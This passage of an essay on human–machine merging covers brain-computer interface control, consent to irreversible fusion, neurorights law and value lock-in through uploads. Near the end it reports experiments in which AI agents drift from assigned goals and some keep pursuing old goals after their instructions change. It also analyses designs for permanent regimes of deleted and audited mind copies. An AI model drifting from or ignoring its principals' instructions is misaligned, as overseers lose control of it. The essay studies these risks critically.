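The participants chose which block to move and steered the arm across the table with their brain signals. With the copilot on, a camera located the blocks and targets, and the arm picked up or put down a block by itself whenever it came within 2.54 centimetres of an available block or target. In a longer test, the paralysed man moved four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not finish without it. It is hard to describe this as a loss of control, because the AI let him do something he otherwise could not. But in one early trial of that test the arm picked up the wrong block, and an onlooker could not have told whether the man had chosen it.

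These results measure success and speed, not whether the participants felt that they had moved the blocks. Other research suggests that people easily come to feel this way. *Consent in flux* reports that Kögel and colleagues interviewed nine users of brain–computer interfaces, who typically described what the machine did as their own action. One woman said that, on about the second day of training, a robotic arm "became my arm". Users also tended to blame themselves for mistakes. One got cross with himself after a wrong command because he thought he hadn't concentrated properly.

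If people take responsibility for a machine's errors, they may also take credit for its successes. Their sense of authorship is then poor evidence of how much they did. A paralysed person may still reasonably care more about having an arm that feels like theirs than about whether they or the machine calculated the grip. But the feeling is less reassuring as a safeguard, because people who feel they are doing everything the machine does have no reason to object when it starts doing something they didn't intend.

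Designers can let a machine steer and give the user a veto. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a system by Batzianoulis and colleagues in which a robot plans its own path around obstacles and monitors the user for error-related potentials, signals the brain produces when a person notices something going wrong. After three to five demonstrations, the robot had learned enough about users' preferences that they needed to intervene much less often. But the software recognised the signals with only about 70% accuracy while the robot was moving, so anyone relying on the veto would often fail to stop the robot, or would stop it unintentionally.

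*Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* summarises work by Douglas and colleagues in which more automation reduced the effort of controlling robots without reducing accuracy. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) adds that sharing control can better preserve people's agency, particularly when the brain signals are hard to read, which is also when a machine acting alone has to guess the most.

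### When AI completes a sentence

Casey Harrell, who has ALS, has used a speech implant longer and more intensively than anyone before him. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* that he used it for more than 3,800 hours at home over nearly two years and kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. Before the implant, he communicated at about seven words a minute through people trained to understand his speech.

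The system turns Harrell's attempts to speak into text. The implant's 256 electrodes record activity in a part of the brain that controls speech. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which English speech sounds he is trying to make. Language models then search a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for the most probable sequence. Harrell can correct the text with his eyes or with a cursor he controls by thought. The system can also read the text aloud in a voice modelled on the one he had before his illness.

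Harrell rated a sentence as correct only if it was exactly what he had tried to say. By that standard, 53.3% of his sentences were right immediately and he corrected another 12.9%. A further 26.1%, or about 48,000 sentences, were mostly correct, and the remaining 7.7% were wrong. When researchers gave him sentences to read out, the system got more than 99% of the words right. That figure is for single words, so it can't be compared directly with his ratings of whole sentences. But Card and colleagues say that accuracy in his own conversations was not consistently as high as in these tests.

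These figures measure how often the text matched his intention, not how much of it came from his brain, because a language model can reach the right word with little information from the electrodes. When he asked someone to turn on the air conditioning, for example, almost any language model would have guessed "conditioning" after "turn on the air". Choosing one word from 125,000 equally likely ones takes about 17 bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), but a predictable word takes far fewer. Harrell was still the author of his request, since he meant every word of it. The model's influence matters more when he wants to say something unexpected, because the model then favors other words.

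The system's mistakes can also be hard for others to spot. Harrell rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" only mostly correct, but it is fluent English, so a listener might think he had meant to mention killer whales. Harrell knows what he meant and can correct it. Someone using a similar system who was too tired to check each sentence would gradually build up a record of statements that didn't quite match what they meant.

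Card and colleagues did not measure whether their participant felt like the author, but his comments suggest he did. In PsyPost's *Unprecedented brain implant allows paralyzed man to completely control his computer*, he says it lets him communicate "more in my natural way of communicating" than any other technology he has experienced. He also enjoys seeing his wife's eyes when she hears his old voice.

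His experience may not carry over to systems that compose more of the message. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) recommends that developers describe software that paraphrases, summarises or predicts what comes next as "co-expression", not literal transcription. It also recommends letting users see how confident the system is, undo its changes quickly and limit how much it completes. A person who tries to say "no" might be grateful if the software turns it into a gracious refusal. But if it did this every day, their friends would come to think they were more gracious than they are.

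### Four bits between brains

All these devices connect one person to a machine. BrainNet, a 2019 experiment, connected three people's brains so that two could help the third play a game like Tetris, but it transmitted very little information. Each of the two senders gave one yes-or-no answer in each of two rounds, so the receiver got at most four bits for each block, fewer than it can take to pick out a single word in Harrell's vocabulary.

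BrainNet's receiver learned what two other people thought about a falling block, but nothing about what else they wanted or how it felt to be them. The receiver also had to know the rules of the game beforehand to make sense of the signals. A short message can still be intimate, and a "yes" can change someone's life. Lyreskog and colleagues worry about future links that could create new desires or intentions in a person, who might be unable to tell where they had come from.

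## Can a person consent to a merger that may be irreversible?

Defenders of merging usually insist that it be voluntary. The hivemind that Danaher and Petersen imagine lets each person choose whether to join, and they name coercion as a main cause of the suffering under collectivist regimes. Their case therefore depends on whether anyone can validly consent to join, which is open to doubt because a merger may change or remove the person who could later regret it.

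### Is joining like selling oneself into slavery?

One objection is that consent is a rule for separate individuals. A surgeon needs a patient's permission because the patient's life belongs to the patient. In a complete hivemind, no member would have a separate life, so recommending such a future while insisting on consent looks inconsistent.

Danaher and Petersen accept that consent might stop mattering in a world where everyone had merged. But people deciding whether to merge don't live in that world, so they should follow the moral rules of their own. Partway through the transition, when individuals and the group matter about equally, requiring consent could still be rational, "even if only for legacy reasons".

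This removes the inconsistency but gives members little protection. Their consent would stop being required just as they became less able to defend themselves, and someone would have to decide when a member no longer counted as an individual. The hivemind would benefit from deciding this early. It would be safer to require consent for as long as any member could object, since a member who objects is clearly still an individual.

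The other objection compares joining a hivemind to agreeing to become a slave. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended people's freedom to run their own lives, but he made an exception for selling oneself into slavery. He argued that others respect a person's voluntary choices for the sake of his liberty, and that a person who sells himself gives up all later use of that liberty, so the principle of freedom cannot require that he be "free not to be free".

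Danaher and Petersen reply that slaves still exist as individuals who suffer the loss of their freedom. Members of a partial hivemind who kept enough individuality could and should have a right to leave. A complete merger would leave no individual to be unfree, so they think it is closer to suicide or voluntary euthanasia than to slavery. If a person can rationally choose to die, especially for something as valuable as an end to suffering, they can also rationally choose to merge.

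Mill's argument doesn't make this distinction, because death also ends every later use of a person's liberty. Taken strictly, it would make suicide wrong as well as slavery. What happens to the slave afterwards seems to better explain why the contract is wrong, and Danaher and Petersen are right about that.

Their comparison with death is weaker. Unlike a dead person, a merged mind would go on acting, with two people's bodies, money and memories. It might raise one person's children and sell the other's house. It could also say it was happy, and other couples might take this as evidence that merging was a good idea. But regret would be better evidence than approval, because it would have arisen despite the preferences the merger had produced.

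People who enter a merger intending it as a kind of death could end up in a kind of slavery, a risk they would not face with euthanasia. Zohny and Savulescu warn that one mind might be "locked out" while the other determined what the pair said and did. The excluded person would still have a point of view but could not act on it or ask for help, and outsiders might see only a contented merged mind.

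Mill thought others should generally let adults take risks. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, an officer may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely dangerous, the officer should warn him and let him decide. This seems to let people gamble with their lives. It is less clear whether it lets them risk permanent captivity, which Mill would not have let anyone choose outright.

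### Choosing a life one cannot imagine

Even a merger that went as planned might be hard to choose rationally. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and changes what they most care about. Her main example is having a first child, but she opens her 2014 book with the choice to become a vampire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*.

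The usual way to make a risky decision is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. For example, a $100 bet on a team with a 50% chance of winning might make a $105 profit if the team wins. The bet is worth 0.5 × $105 − 0.5 × $100, or $2.50 on average. Someone deciding whether to merge can't do this calculation, because they can't put a value on life as a merged person without knowing what it is like. They also don't know whether to judge that life by the values they have now or the ones they would have afterwards.

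A person who merges with a machine might change so much that their future self's happiness would not count as theirs. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears it will change him. The man tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

As *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017) explains, Paul argues only that such choices can't be rational by what she takes to be her culture's standard model of decision-making. Her critics have tried to rescue that model in several ways.

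Some say people can learn what a new life is like from similar experiences. Elizabeth Harman suggests that a person who has cared for a much younger sibling already knows something about being a parent. Paul answers that a person who knows enough from such experience has already been through the transformation. For merging, the closest experiences would be temporary brain links and perhaps very close marriages. These may still be too different from merging, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument from similar experiences is weakest for radical changes such as gaining a new sense.

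Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue that people can know an experience is good without knowing what it is like. They imagine a mystery box: everyone who looks inside has a good experience, but none of them can describe it. It seems rational to look. Paul (2019) objects that a woman may learn from others that motherhood would make her happier and still not know what it would be like, and that not knowing this matters to most people who make this kind of choice.

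Merging also differs from the mystery box because it might change the standards by which people judge it. People trust reports about the box because looking inside presumably leaves the viewers' standards alone. If a brain link made its users easier to please, all of them might praise it whether or not it had improved their lives. Early users would also be volunteers who expected to like it, so a cautious person could not learn much from their satisfaction. The philosopher Sarah Moss points out that a statistic about a group doesn't tell a person their own chances unless they can rule out being an exception.

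Rachel McKinnon's reply is more helpful. She argues that a trans person who faces severe depression and a risk of suicide can rationally choose to transition without knowing exactly what it will be like, because the alternative is so bad. The same reasoning could justify a risky implant for someone who can't move or speak. It is a weaker justification for a healthy person who wants to merge out of curiosity or to keep up with competitors.

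Richard Pettigrew would collect evidence about how people's preferences change and weigh the values of a person's past, present and future selves against one another. Paul objects that this treats future selves as other people. In a fusion, treating them that way would be partly correct, because the future self would also descend from someone else. The result would depend heavily on the weights. If each self counted in proportion to how long it lasted, the values of an upload expecting to live for a thousand years could outweigh those of the person deciding whether to create it.

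Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience for the sake of revelation, that is, to find out what it is like. This is a good reason to try a temporary link but a poor reason to merge permanently, because the person who was curious might no longer exist to find out.

Not knowing what a merger will be like need not make consent to it worthless. People agree to have children under similar ignorance, and few people think this makes their agreement invalid. *Consent in flux* distinguishes whether consent was valid when given from whether it still has authority later. A patient can validly agree to an implant, its surgical risks and its planned removal, but this doesn't settle whether doctors should remove it years later, when it may have come to feel like part of the patient. Consent given once at the start authorises less the longer and deeper the merger is.

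### A merger in three stages

Suppose a couple, Vera and Tomas, merge gradually. They start with removable headbands, move on to implants, and finally let each brain store part of the other's memory.

| Stage | Who can end it? | What would they lose? | Whose later judgement counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-month trial of headbands that send moods and short messages | Either of them, at once | A pleasant way to keep in touch | Each person's own, since both know life with and without the link |
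| Five years of daily use with implants | Either can switch off the link, but removing an implant takes a surgeon | Habits, skills and perhaps a job that depend on the link | Each person's own, ideally after some time with the link off |
| Shared memory, with parts of each person's past only in the other's brain | Neither can leave without taking memories from the other | Part of both their pasts | Disputed, because the people they are now may disagree with the people who agreed to merge |

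Vera and Tomas would learn from a successful trial whether they liked the headbands, but they would learn very little about shared memory. Vera might enjoy feeling that Tomas was cheerful at work and still hate finding his childhood memories mixed up with hers.

People can also be transformed gradually, without any single transforming step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives love as an example. Smiling at someone or having coffee or dinner with them changes little, yet decades later each partner may have become someone they could not have imagined. Vera and Tomas could likewise agree to every small upgrade without ever deciding whether they wanted the result. At each review, they should therefore compare their lives with how they lived before the trial as well as before the latest upgrade.

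*Consent in flux* recommends that people with implants meet regularly with researchers to consent again. The default at these meetings would matter a great deal. A partner with doubts would have to start a quarrel if the link continued unless someone objected, but not if it lapsed unless both agreed to renew it. At the third stage, though, a lapse would itself make them lose memories, so the couple would need to decide before either brain held the only copy of any memory.

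Suppose Tomas wants to leave at the third stage and Vera does not. Zohny and Savulescu think it is unclear why anyone should have to share their experiences with another person, so a "divorce" may be justified, though the other partner's interests would still count. This seems right, but Tomas's exit would take part of Vera's past from her against her will, just as removing Rita Leggett's implant took away her warning system. One person's right to leave can therefore conflict with another's right to keep what they have become. Designers could prevent much of this conflict by ensuring that a full copy of each person's own memories stays in that person's brain or on a device they control.

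Privacy is harder to restore. Once Tomas has learned Vera's secrets, switching off the link won't make him forget them. Zohny and Savulescu discuss a linked pair in which one partner wants to tell others about a shared experience that the other regards as private. They think the couple could balance one partner's wish to speak against the other's wish for silence, as people do after taking a trip together. That works for experiences they had together, but less well for what Vera did before they met, which may also involve friends who never agreed to share anything with Tomas. Vera would need to keep such memories out of the link from the start, because she couldn't take them back later.

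### Instructions to a future self

Vera could try to protect herself with an advance directive, a document that records what a person wants to happen if they later lose the capacity to decide. Hers might say that the merger must end if it turns her against her deepest values. Zohny and Savulescu think such directives could usefully limit how far a merger goes and set conditions for disconnecting. A directive would help most if the merger left her confused or unable to speak for herself.

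An advance directive is hard to apply if the person who wrote it is competent, happy and no longer interested in what it says. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a patient with Parkinson's disease who agrees to deep brain stimulation on condition that it preserve her personality. Her tremor improves, but she becomes more impulsive and takes up different interests. When doctors offer an adjustment that might reverse these changes, she refuses because she likes who she is now. Following her directive would override a competent adult, but ignoring it would defeat its purpose. Zohny and Savulescu conclude that directives are not well suited to resolving such cases.

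*Consent in flux* argues that people who have lived with an implant should not have their autonomy doubted merely because their preferences have changed, and that a competent person's current wishes usually deserve substantial weight. It also cites Hurst and Bobier's case against overriding such wishes with Ulysses contracts, in which people bind themselves in advance to ignore their own later change of mind.

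This is persuasive when people change their minds because of what they have learned. It is less so when the device has changed their minds for them, and a document that only lists values to preserve gives no way to distinguish the two cases. Vera might do better to write a directive that sets a procedure, requiring the link to be switched off for a month every year, whatever she and Tomas want at the time, and letting them decide afterwards whether to restart it. She could then think about the decision without the link, and her earlier self would have no veto over it. This would not help if the link had permanently altered her brain, or if she and Tomas had fused and there was no longer a separate Vera to consult.

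### What the law protects

Existing law and international norms cover brain data much more fully than they cover leaving a merger. Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to require that science and technology serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. Under the amendment, legislation sets the conditions for using technology on people and must especially protect brain activity and the information derived from it, according to a summary by the law firm Carey.

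The amendment has had some effect. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells EEG headsets, to delete the brain data it held on Guido Girardi, a former senator who helped initiate the reform. But Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* reports that some commentators think ordinary privacy law could have supported much of this result. In 2024 Chile's public health authority decided that the headset was not a medical device, which put it outside the authority's usual jurisdiction. By April 2026 the Senate had passed a bill with detailed rules, but a committee of the lower house was still hearing experts on it.

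Chile's constitution therefore protects mental integrity in principle without explicitly stating a right to leave a brain link. The remedy in the Emotiv case, which was to order the company to delete its files, would also be of little use to Vera, because a court can't order Tomas to delete his memories.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, deals more directly with the freedom to stop using the technology. According to The Sociable's *UN finalizes neurotech ethics draft, to be adopted at General Conference* (2025), the draft that governments agreed on that May required that people be free to refuse neurotechnology or stop using it at any time. The adopted text keeps the principle that people may choose at any time whether to use it. A guide by UNESCO's Canadian, German and British national commissions adds that use at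 work must be strictly voluntary, with a right to opt out at any time, and that consumer devices should have simple opt-out features.

The Recommendation is not legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* points out, though it could influence later laws. Its provisions on enhancement would restrict mergers more than an opt-out does. It calls on countries to prohibit direct or indirect pressure on people to enhance themselves, and to prohibit enhancement that undermines human dignity, identity or equal opportunity. On a strict reading, the second prohibition could forbid two healthy adults from fusing even if both wanted to, because fusing would end their separate identities. On a looser reading, it would forbid only changes of identity that people had not chosen, so whether a merger was allowed would again depend on the quality of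 their consent.

For an implant, even a right to withdraw is ambiguous. *Consent in flux* points out that someone who leaves a study may want to keep the device, so leaving should not automatically mean surgery to remove it. China's guidelines on brain–computer interfaces let participants withdraw at any time but don't explain how this works for implants. Hubei province has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing an implant, and *Consent in flux* warns that hospitals may treat removal as the default without a matching arrangement for people who want to keep theirs.

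*A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* makes a stricter proposal: a halt to non-medical implants until researchers understand their effects on the mind. This would stop companies from selling people a change that nobody could describe to them. Patients with medical implants could meanwhile supply some of the missing evidence, although they can't show how a healthy person would respond to an implant.

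### If the link can change the wish to leave

All these rights work only if a person who ought to leave wants to. Zohny and Savulescu show how this could fail in the case of Sarah, the therapy patient who wears a band of electrodes to communicate with her partner. Whenever she begins to question the relationship, he secretly uses mild electrical stimulation to make her feel more attached to him and less inclined to take risks. She thinks her feelings have changed naturally. Present-day stimulation may not be able to do this reliably, but a more precise device might.

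Sarah can take off the band whenever she likes, but this does not help her because she does not want to. A legal right to withdraw fails for the same reason, as do regular requests for renewed consent, because she would sincerely say yes each time. The rule that a competent person's current wishes should prevail would protect what her partner has done to her. *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies* raises the same problem in medicine, where a treatment may alter the neural processes that a patient needs to give consent.

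Other safeguards don't depend on what Sarah wants. A device that can't stimulate the brain can't change her feelings in this way, though messages could still persuade her. Zohny and Savulescu suggest that the law could make manufacturers show users exactly what an interface is doing and warn them if a partner uses it without authorisation. They note that this might even make abuse easier to prove than in ordinary relationships, where it often leaves no record. However, they also note that a skilled partner could hack the software. Sarah might also ignore a warning if the stimulation had made her trust her partner enough, so a copy of the warning should go to someone outside the relationship.

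That outsider might need the power to switch off the link without Sarah's agreement. This power could also be used to control her, for instance if her family disliked her partner. Letting the outsider only pause the link would reduce that danger. If Sarah still wanted to go back after a month without stimulation, knowing what her partner had done, the outsider would have much weaker grounds for stopping her.

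## How could merging fix values in place permanently?

Sarah's partner used a machine to stop her from changing her mind about him. With more precise technology, people might do something similar to themselves, and rulers might do it to everyone who came after them. Past regimes never managed this because their leaders died and nobody could fully control what the next generation believed, but merging might remove both obstacles.

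### What counts as lock-in

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill takes his definition of value lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023). AGI is artificial general intelligence, which they take to mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. On their definition, global value lock-in happens at a particular time if:

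- before that time, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values;
- after it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

This describes a fall in uncertainty about the future, and the world can still change afterward. Suppose either the United States or China will dominate the world once someone builds a superhuman AI. MacAskill expects that laws and governments might still change dramatically over the following centuries, whichever country won. But the outcome would already have settled much about which values guided those changes.

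The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in as key aspects of the future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because whether a change is almost impossible depends on whose abilities count. A dictator who had edited himself never to doubt his own laws could still repeal them, in the sense that nobody would stop him, but he never would. They admit that their own definition also has a drawback, because it treats a ruler who rashly fixes his current opinions the same as a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

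The definition also covers only the powerful. If a thousand uploaded hermits with no influence on anyone else made their faith unshakeable, they would fix their own values, but the world's values could still change.

### Four ways to stop values changing

MacAskill describes several technologies that would give people more control over the distant future. Merging, and uploading in particular, could supply four of them.

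**Immortality** would let the same people hold power indefinitely. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate his personality closely. The Soviet Union would then never have needed a successor. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Presumably rivals, rebels and foreign armies remove most dictators before old age does.

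**Exact copying** would reduce the threat from rivals. In MacAskill's example, every member of the Politburo, the police and the army is a copy of Stalin, and such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered. This assumes the copies would cooperate. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could conflict as each pursued its own happiness. The original Stalin purged his own party in a terror that killed about a million people, which suggests that his copies might not stay united for long.

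**Designing new minds** would let one generation choose the values of the next. MacAskill thinks people in a future dictatorship would be more likely to sincerely approve of it than to secretly hate it, because someone would have designed them to approve. The dictator would then hardly need a secret police. A free society could lock in its values this way too. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works similarly, parents could end it by making sure their children share their morality.

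**Strong self-modification** is the ability to choose precisely which beliefs and preferences one will have. People can already change themselves a little by finding new friends, meditating or taking drugs. An upload's beliefs would be in its code, so someone who understood the code well enough could rewrite them. With sufficiently advanced neuroscience, people might be able to do the same to a biological brain. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who makes himself so certain of his faith that no evidence could change his mind. A party loyalist might make her preference for the party permanent to prove her devotion. Moderate people might do it too, if their neighbours came to expect everyone to have an unshakeable horror of racism or communism.

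Some modifications would last because they remove any motive to reverse them. If a zealot chose to want to obey his religious teacher, and to want to keep that desire, he would never have a reason to undo the change.

Even so, fixing a belief doesn't fix everything that follows from it. Christians who were equally certain of their faith took opposite sides over slavery. The zealot might stay certain of his religion for ten thousand years and still change his mind repeatedly about what it required, unless he had fixed those opinions too.

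### How a computer could keep a mind from decaying

A mind that lasted for millions of years would have to survive a great many hardware faults. Engineers already know how to protect data against such faults, by a method called digital error correction. Applied to a stored mind, a simple version would work like this:

1. The computer stores the mind as bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A slightly weak or noisy signal still reads as one or the other, so small disturbances don't build up from copy to copy.
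2. It keeps several copies of each bit on separate pieces of hardware.
3. At regular intervals it compares the copies and resets any odd one out to match the majority.
4. While the mind is running, several machines carry out each part of the calculation, and the most common result goes on to the next part.
5. The operators keep complete backups in distant places and replace any that a fire or an earthquake destroys.

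Suppose a mind takes up a petabyte, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, and each bit has a 1.5-in-100-billion chance of flipping each day. An unprotected bit would have less than a 1% chance of going a billion years without a flip. With three copies of each bit and a daily majority vote, an error would get through only if two copies flipped on the same day, but with so many bits, about two million errors would still get through over a billion years. With five copies, three would have to flip on the same day, and the chance of even one error in the whole mind in that time would be about 1 in 10,000.

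The storage problem looks solvable if, as the calculation assumes, bit flips happen independently of one another and somebody keeps replacing worn-out hardware. Finnveden and colleagues compare stored minds with writing, which preserved the words of the Bible's authors but not enough of their thinking for anyone to know what they would have said about new technologies. People could ask a stored mind for its views on them. Formation Research, which studies the risks of lock-in, contrasts digital rulers with North Korea's leaders, who have each differed in personality, health and competence despite the regime's efforts to stay the same.

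But error correction protects a mind only from faults in the machine. If an uploaded ruler reads a persuasive book and abandons his ideology, the machine has made no error, and the majority vote will preserve his new opinions.

### Armies of one person

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed a way to stop that kind of change as well. Shulman's superorganism is a group of related emulations, or uploads, who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The group saves one member's mind while that member is loyal and working well. It tests copies in staged situations and inspects their software for signs of disloyalty. Then it puts as many copies to work as it needs. It deletes each one after a short time, before its values can drift far, and replaces it with a fresh copy from the same saved state.

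Suppose that an emulation has a 1% chance of changing its values in a year of work. If a government had a million copies and replaced them all every night with fresh copies of the original, about 28 would change their values on an average day, but the changes would never accumulate because those copies would be gone by morning. This works only if copies change for different reasons. Identical minds would probably react identically to the same argument, so an argument that persuaded one emulated police officer might persuade the whole force before the nightly replacement.

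Most people would object to being deleted every evening. Shulman thinks some would accept it because they care about psychological continuity and would regard losing a day as no worse than forgetting a night out. Others might accept it for a cause. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, as long as other copies of her carried on her projects.

Shulman also expects superorganisms to outcompete emulations that want to survive. If emulations were cheap to copy, wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of running the computers, and a group that was even slightly more productive could then drive everyone else out of the market. In a war, a superorganism could accept the loss of 90% of its members, because it could replace them once it built new hardware. A government staffed by such copies could assign a copy to watch each resident.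 Shulman notes that it might use this power to enforce a liberal democratic constitution, or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

The economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book about a society of emulations, disputed the competitive part of this in *Shulman On Superorgs* (Hanson, 2011). In nature and human history, small groups such as teams and firms share values much more closely than nations do, apparently because keeping values aligned gets harder as groups grow. Copies that adapt to different jobs learn different things, which may be hard to combine in one mind. A superorganism that kept deleting its specialists and starting again from one all-rounder would therefore innovate slowly. Hanson thinks that contracts and property rights would secure most of the same cooperation at lower cost, and that emulation organisations would be only somewhat larger than today's.

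Hanson gives good reasons to doubt that superorganisms would take over the world by being better at business. Those reasons are less reassuring about a government that had already taken over, because it could tolerate a lot of inefficiency if it had no competitors left.

### How rarely would values have to change?

Suppose that whoever holds power has a 1% chance each year of replacing their values. The chance that they still hold the original values after *n* years is 0.99ⁿ. If many separate societies each ran this risk, about half would have lost their original values after 69 years, and only about one in 23,000 would still hold them after a thousand years.

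For a society's values to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the yearly chance of change, *r*, has to satisfy (1 − *r*)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.9. That makes *r* about one in ten million, some 95,000 times lower than 1%. We could never confirm from history that a society was this stable. Even a thousand societies that each kept their values for a thousand years would provide only a million years of evidence, and at that rate a single change takes more than nine million years on average.

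The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, but MacAskill thinks rulers could reduce it. Suppose the leaders of a world government are very likely to keep power for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, then use those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with a rocket moving fast enough never to fall back.

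Seventeen such periods, each twice as long as the one before, add up to more than a million years. If the leaders had a 90% chance of getting through each period, they would have about a 17% chance of getting through all seventeen. To raise that to 90%, they would need a 99.4% chance each time. If their risk of failure started at 10% but halved with every period, they would have about an 81% chance of never failing. A regime that was fragile at first could therefore become permanent if its leaders learned quickly enough.

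This matters for merging because the early periods might not need advanced technology. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have done something like this, if the values in their constitution survive long enough for AI to enforce them. Finnveden and colleagues also think a regime could gradually become more stable, so there might never be an obvious moment when values locked in.

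However, leaders who secured a million years in power might not keep the same values, because they would have a very long time to change their minds.

### Does living forever make values stable?

Hanson doubts that immortality fixes values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022), a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he observes that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, "and yet their values often greatly change". People also change their values during their lives. Software is immortal too, but its values often change, and it "consistently rots".

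The comparison with firms and cities is weaker than it looks, because their values change partly through turnover. Employees retire, citizens die, and the newcomers want different things. A government consisting of one uploaded mind would have no newcomers. Individual people are a better comparison, since someone can keep the same brain all their life and still lose their religion at fifty. But an uploaded mind, unlike a person today, could be restored from an earlier backup, which would undo such a change.

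The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) describes a related conjecture, which he calls "Hanson's law of computing", that any software system, including an advanced intelligence, inevitably becomes less flexible and more fragile over time. If this is true of uploads, it would help lock-in at first, because an inflexible ruler is less likely to revise their values. Later it would undermine lock-in, because a ruler who could no longer adapt would make mistakes that rivals could exploit. Restoring an early backup would bring back the ruler's flexibility, but the backup would know nothing about the world it had to govern.

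Hanson also objects that a world of immortals could easily have no dominant power. Bacteria compete fiercely, and biologists thought until recently that individual bacteria were immortal. For one set of values to last forever, its holders would have to keep those values stable and also impose them on everyone else. Only one scenario in MacAskill's book seems to Hanson even remotely adequate for this, in which a single AI improves so quickly that it overtakes all of humanity, and he is sceptical of it.

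MacAskill's later essay also suggests that if technology made territory much easier to defend than to conquer, several powers could each hold on to what they had without needing to dominate the others. He thinks this could happen if people settled other star systems and nobody could successfully attack one. Each power would still have to keep its own values from changing.

Hanson adds that even a dominant power would probably meet alien competitors in about a billion years, so "forever" is an exaggeration. Finnveden and colleagues accept this kind of limit. They count values as locked in if they last for at least millions of years and greatly affect how good the long-run future is.

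### Checking minds against stored originals

Finnveden and colleagues agree with Hanson that minds might change as they learn. An AI that kept its goals in a separate file could learn without changing them. Humans don't seem to be built that way, since their values are spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that value systems are so complex and largely implicit that nobody could write one down as a mathematical function. An upload would presumably inherit this structure, so an engineer couldn't preserve an uploaded Stalin's values by locking one part of his code.

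*AGI and Lock-in* answers that a regime could store the entire mind and consult it. Whenever an important new question came up, the regime could start a fresh copy and tell it only what it needed to know. To keep the verdict from depending on how the facts were presented, it could start several copies, give them the arguments in different orders and let them discuss the question. Copies that had learned little could supervise copies that had learned a lot. If some argument regularly turned copies against the regime's principles, the regime could keep them from hearing it. In the extreme case, it could stop all progress in philosophy, or even in technology, so that no new questions arose.

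A copy's verdict would depend heavily on how it was briefed. If a copy of Stalin from 1953 had to decide a dispute over mining rights on a distant moon in the year 9000, someone would have to explain almost everything to him first. His verdict would be worthless if he learned too little, but learning enough to judge well might change how he thinks. Finnveden and colleagues recognise that it can be hard to tell a corrupted judgement from a sensible response to new facts. Letting copies help decide how to brief other copies would reduce the problem, but whoever supplied the information would still have some power over the result.

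Current AI agents offer a little evidence about how minds that follow a goal can lose it. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, found that all the agents they tested drifted from their instructions to some extent during long tasks, partly because the agents increasingly imitated patterns in the record of the task so far. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They told each agent to maximise the profits of a simulated hedge fund, then sent it news and messages that pressed it to reduce emissions instead. Every model except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, stuck to its goal for 30 rounds.

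The newer models did worse when they took over a fund from GPT-4o-mini and could see its record. Several continued that model's drift, and some seemed to recognise the correct goal but failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. In another test, the researchers changed an agent's instructions partway through, and two models usually kept pursuing the old goal. A record of past behaviour can therefore make an agent keep its original goal as well as drift from it.

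The experiment shows a way that checking against originals could fail, although its models date from 2024 and 2025, and following an instruction for 30 rounds is very different from holding a value for a million years. A fresh copy that takes over a government will need to read its predecessor's files, and if the predecessor had drifted, reading them might make the copy drift too. Finnveden and colleagues foresee that whatever affected the mind being tested could also affect the testers. They hope that at least a few testers would stay loyal and raise the alarm.

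Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution could, more likely than not, eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to, though they concede that they can't identify every possible source. This is compatible with much of what Hanson says. His examples show that values change when nobody takes extreme measures to stop them. Finnveden and colleagues describe a regime that would take such measures, and would give up growth, discovery and free discussion if it had to. No firm or city has ever had both the means and the desire to do that.

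### What would merging itself add?

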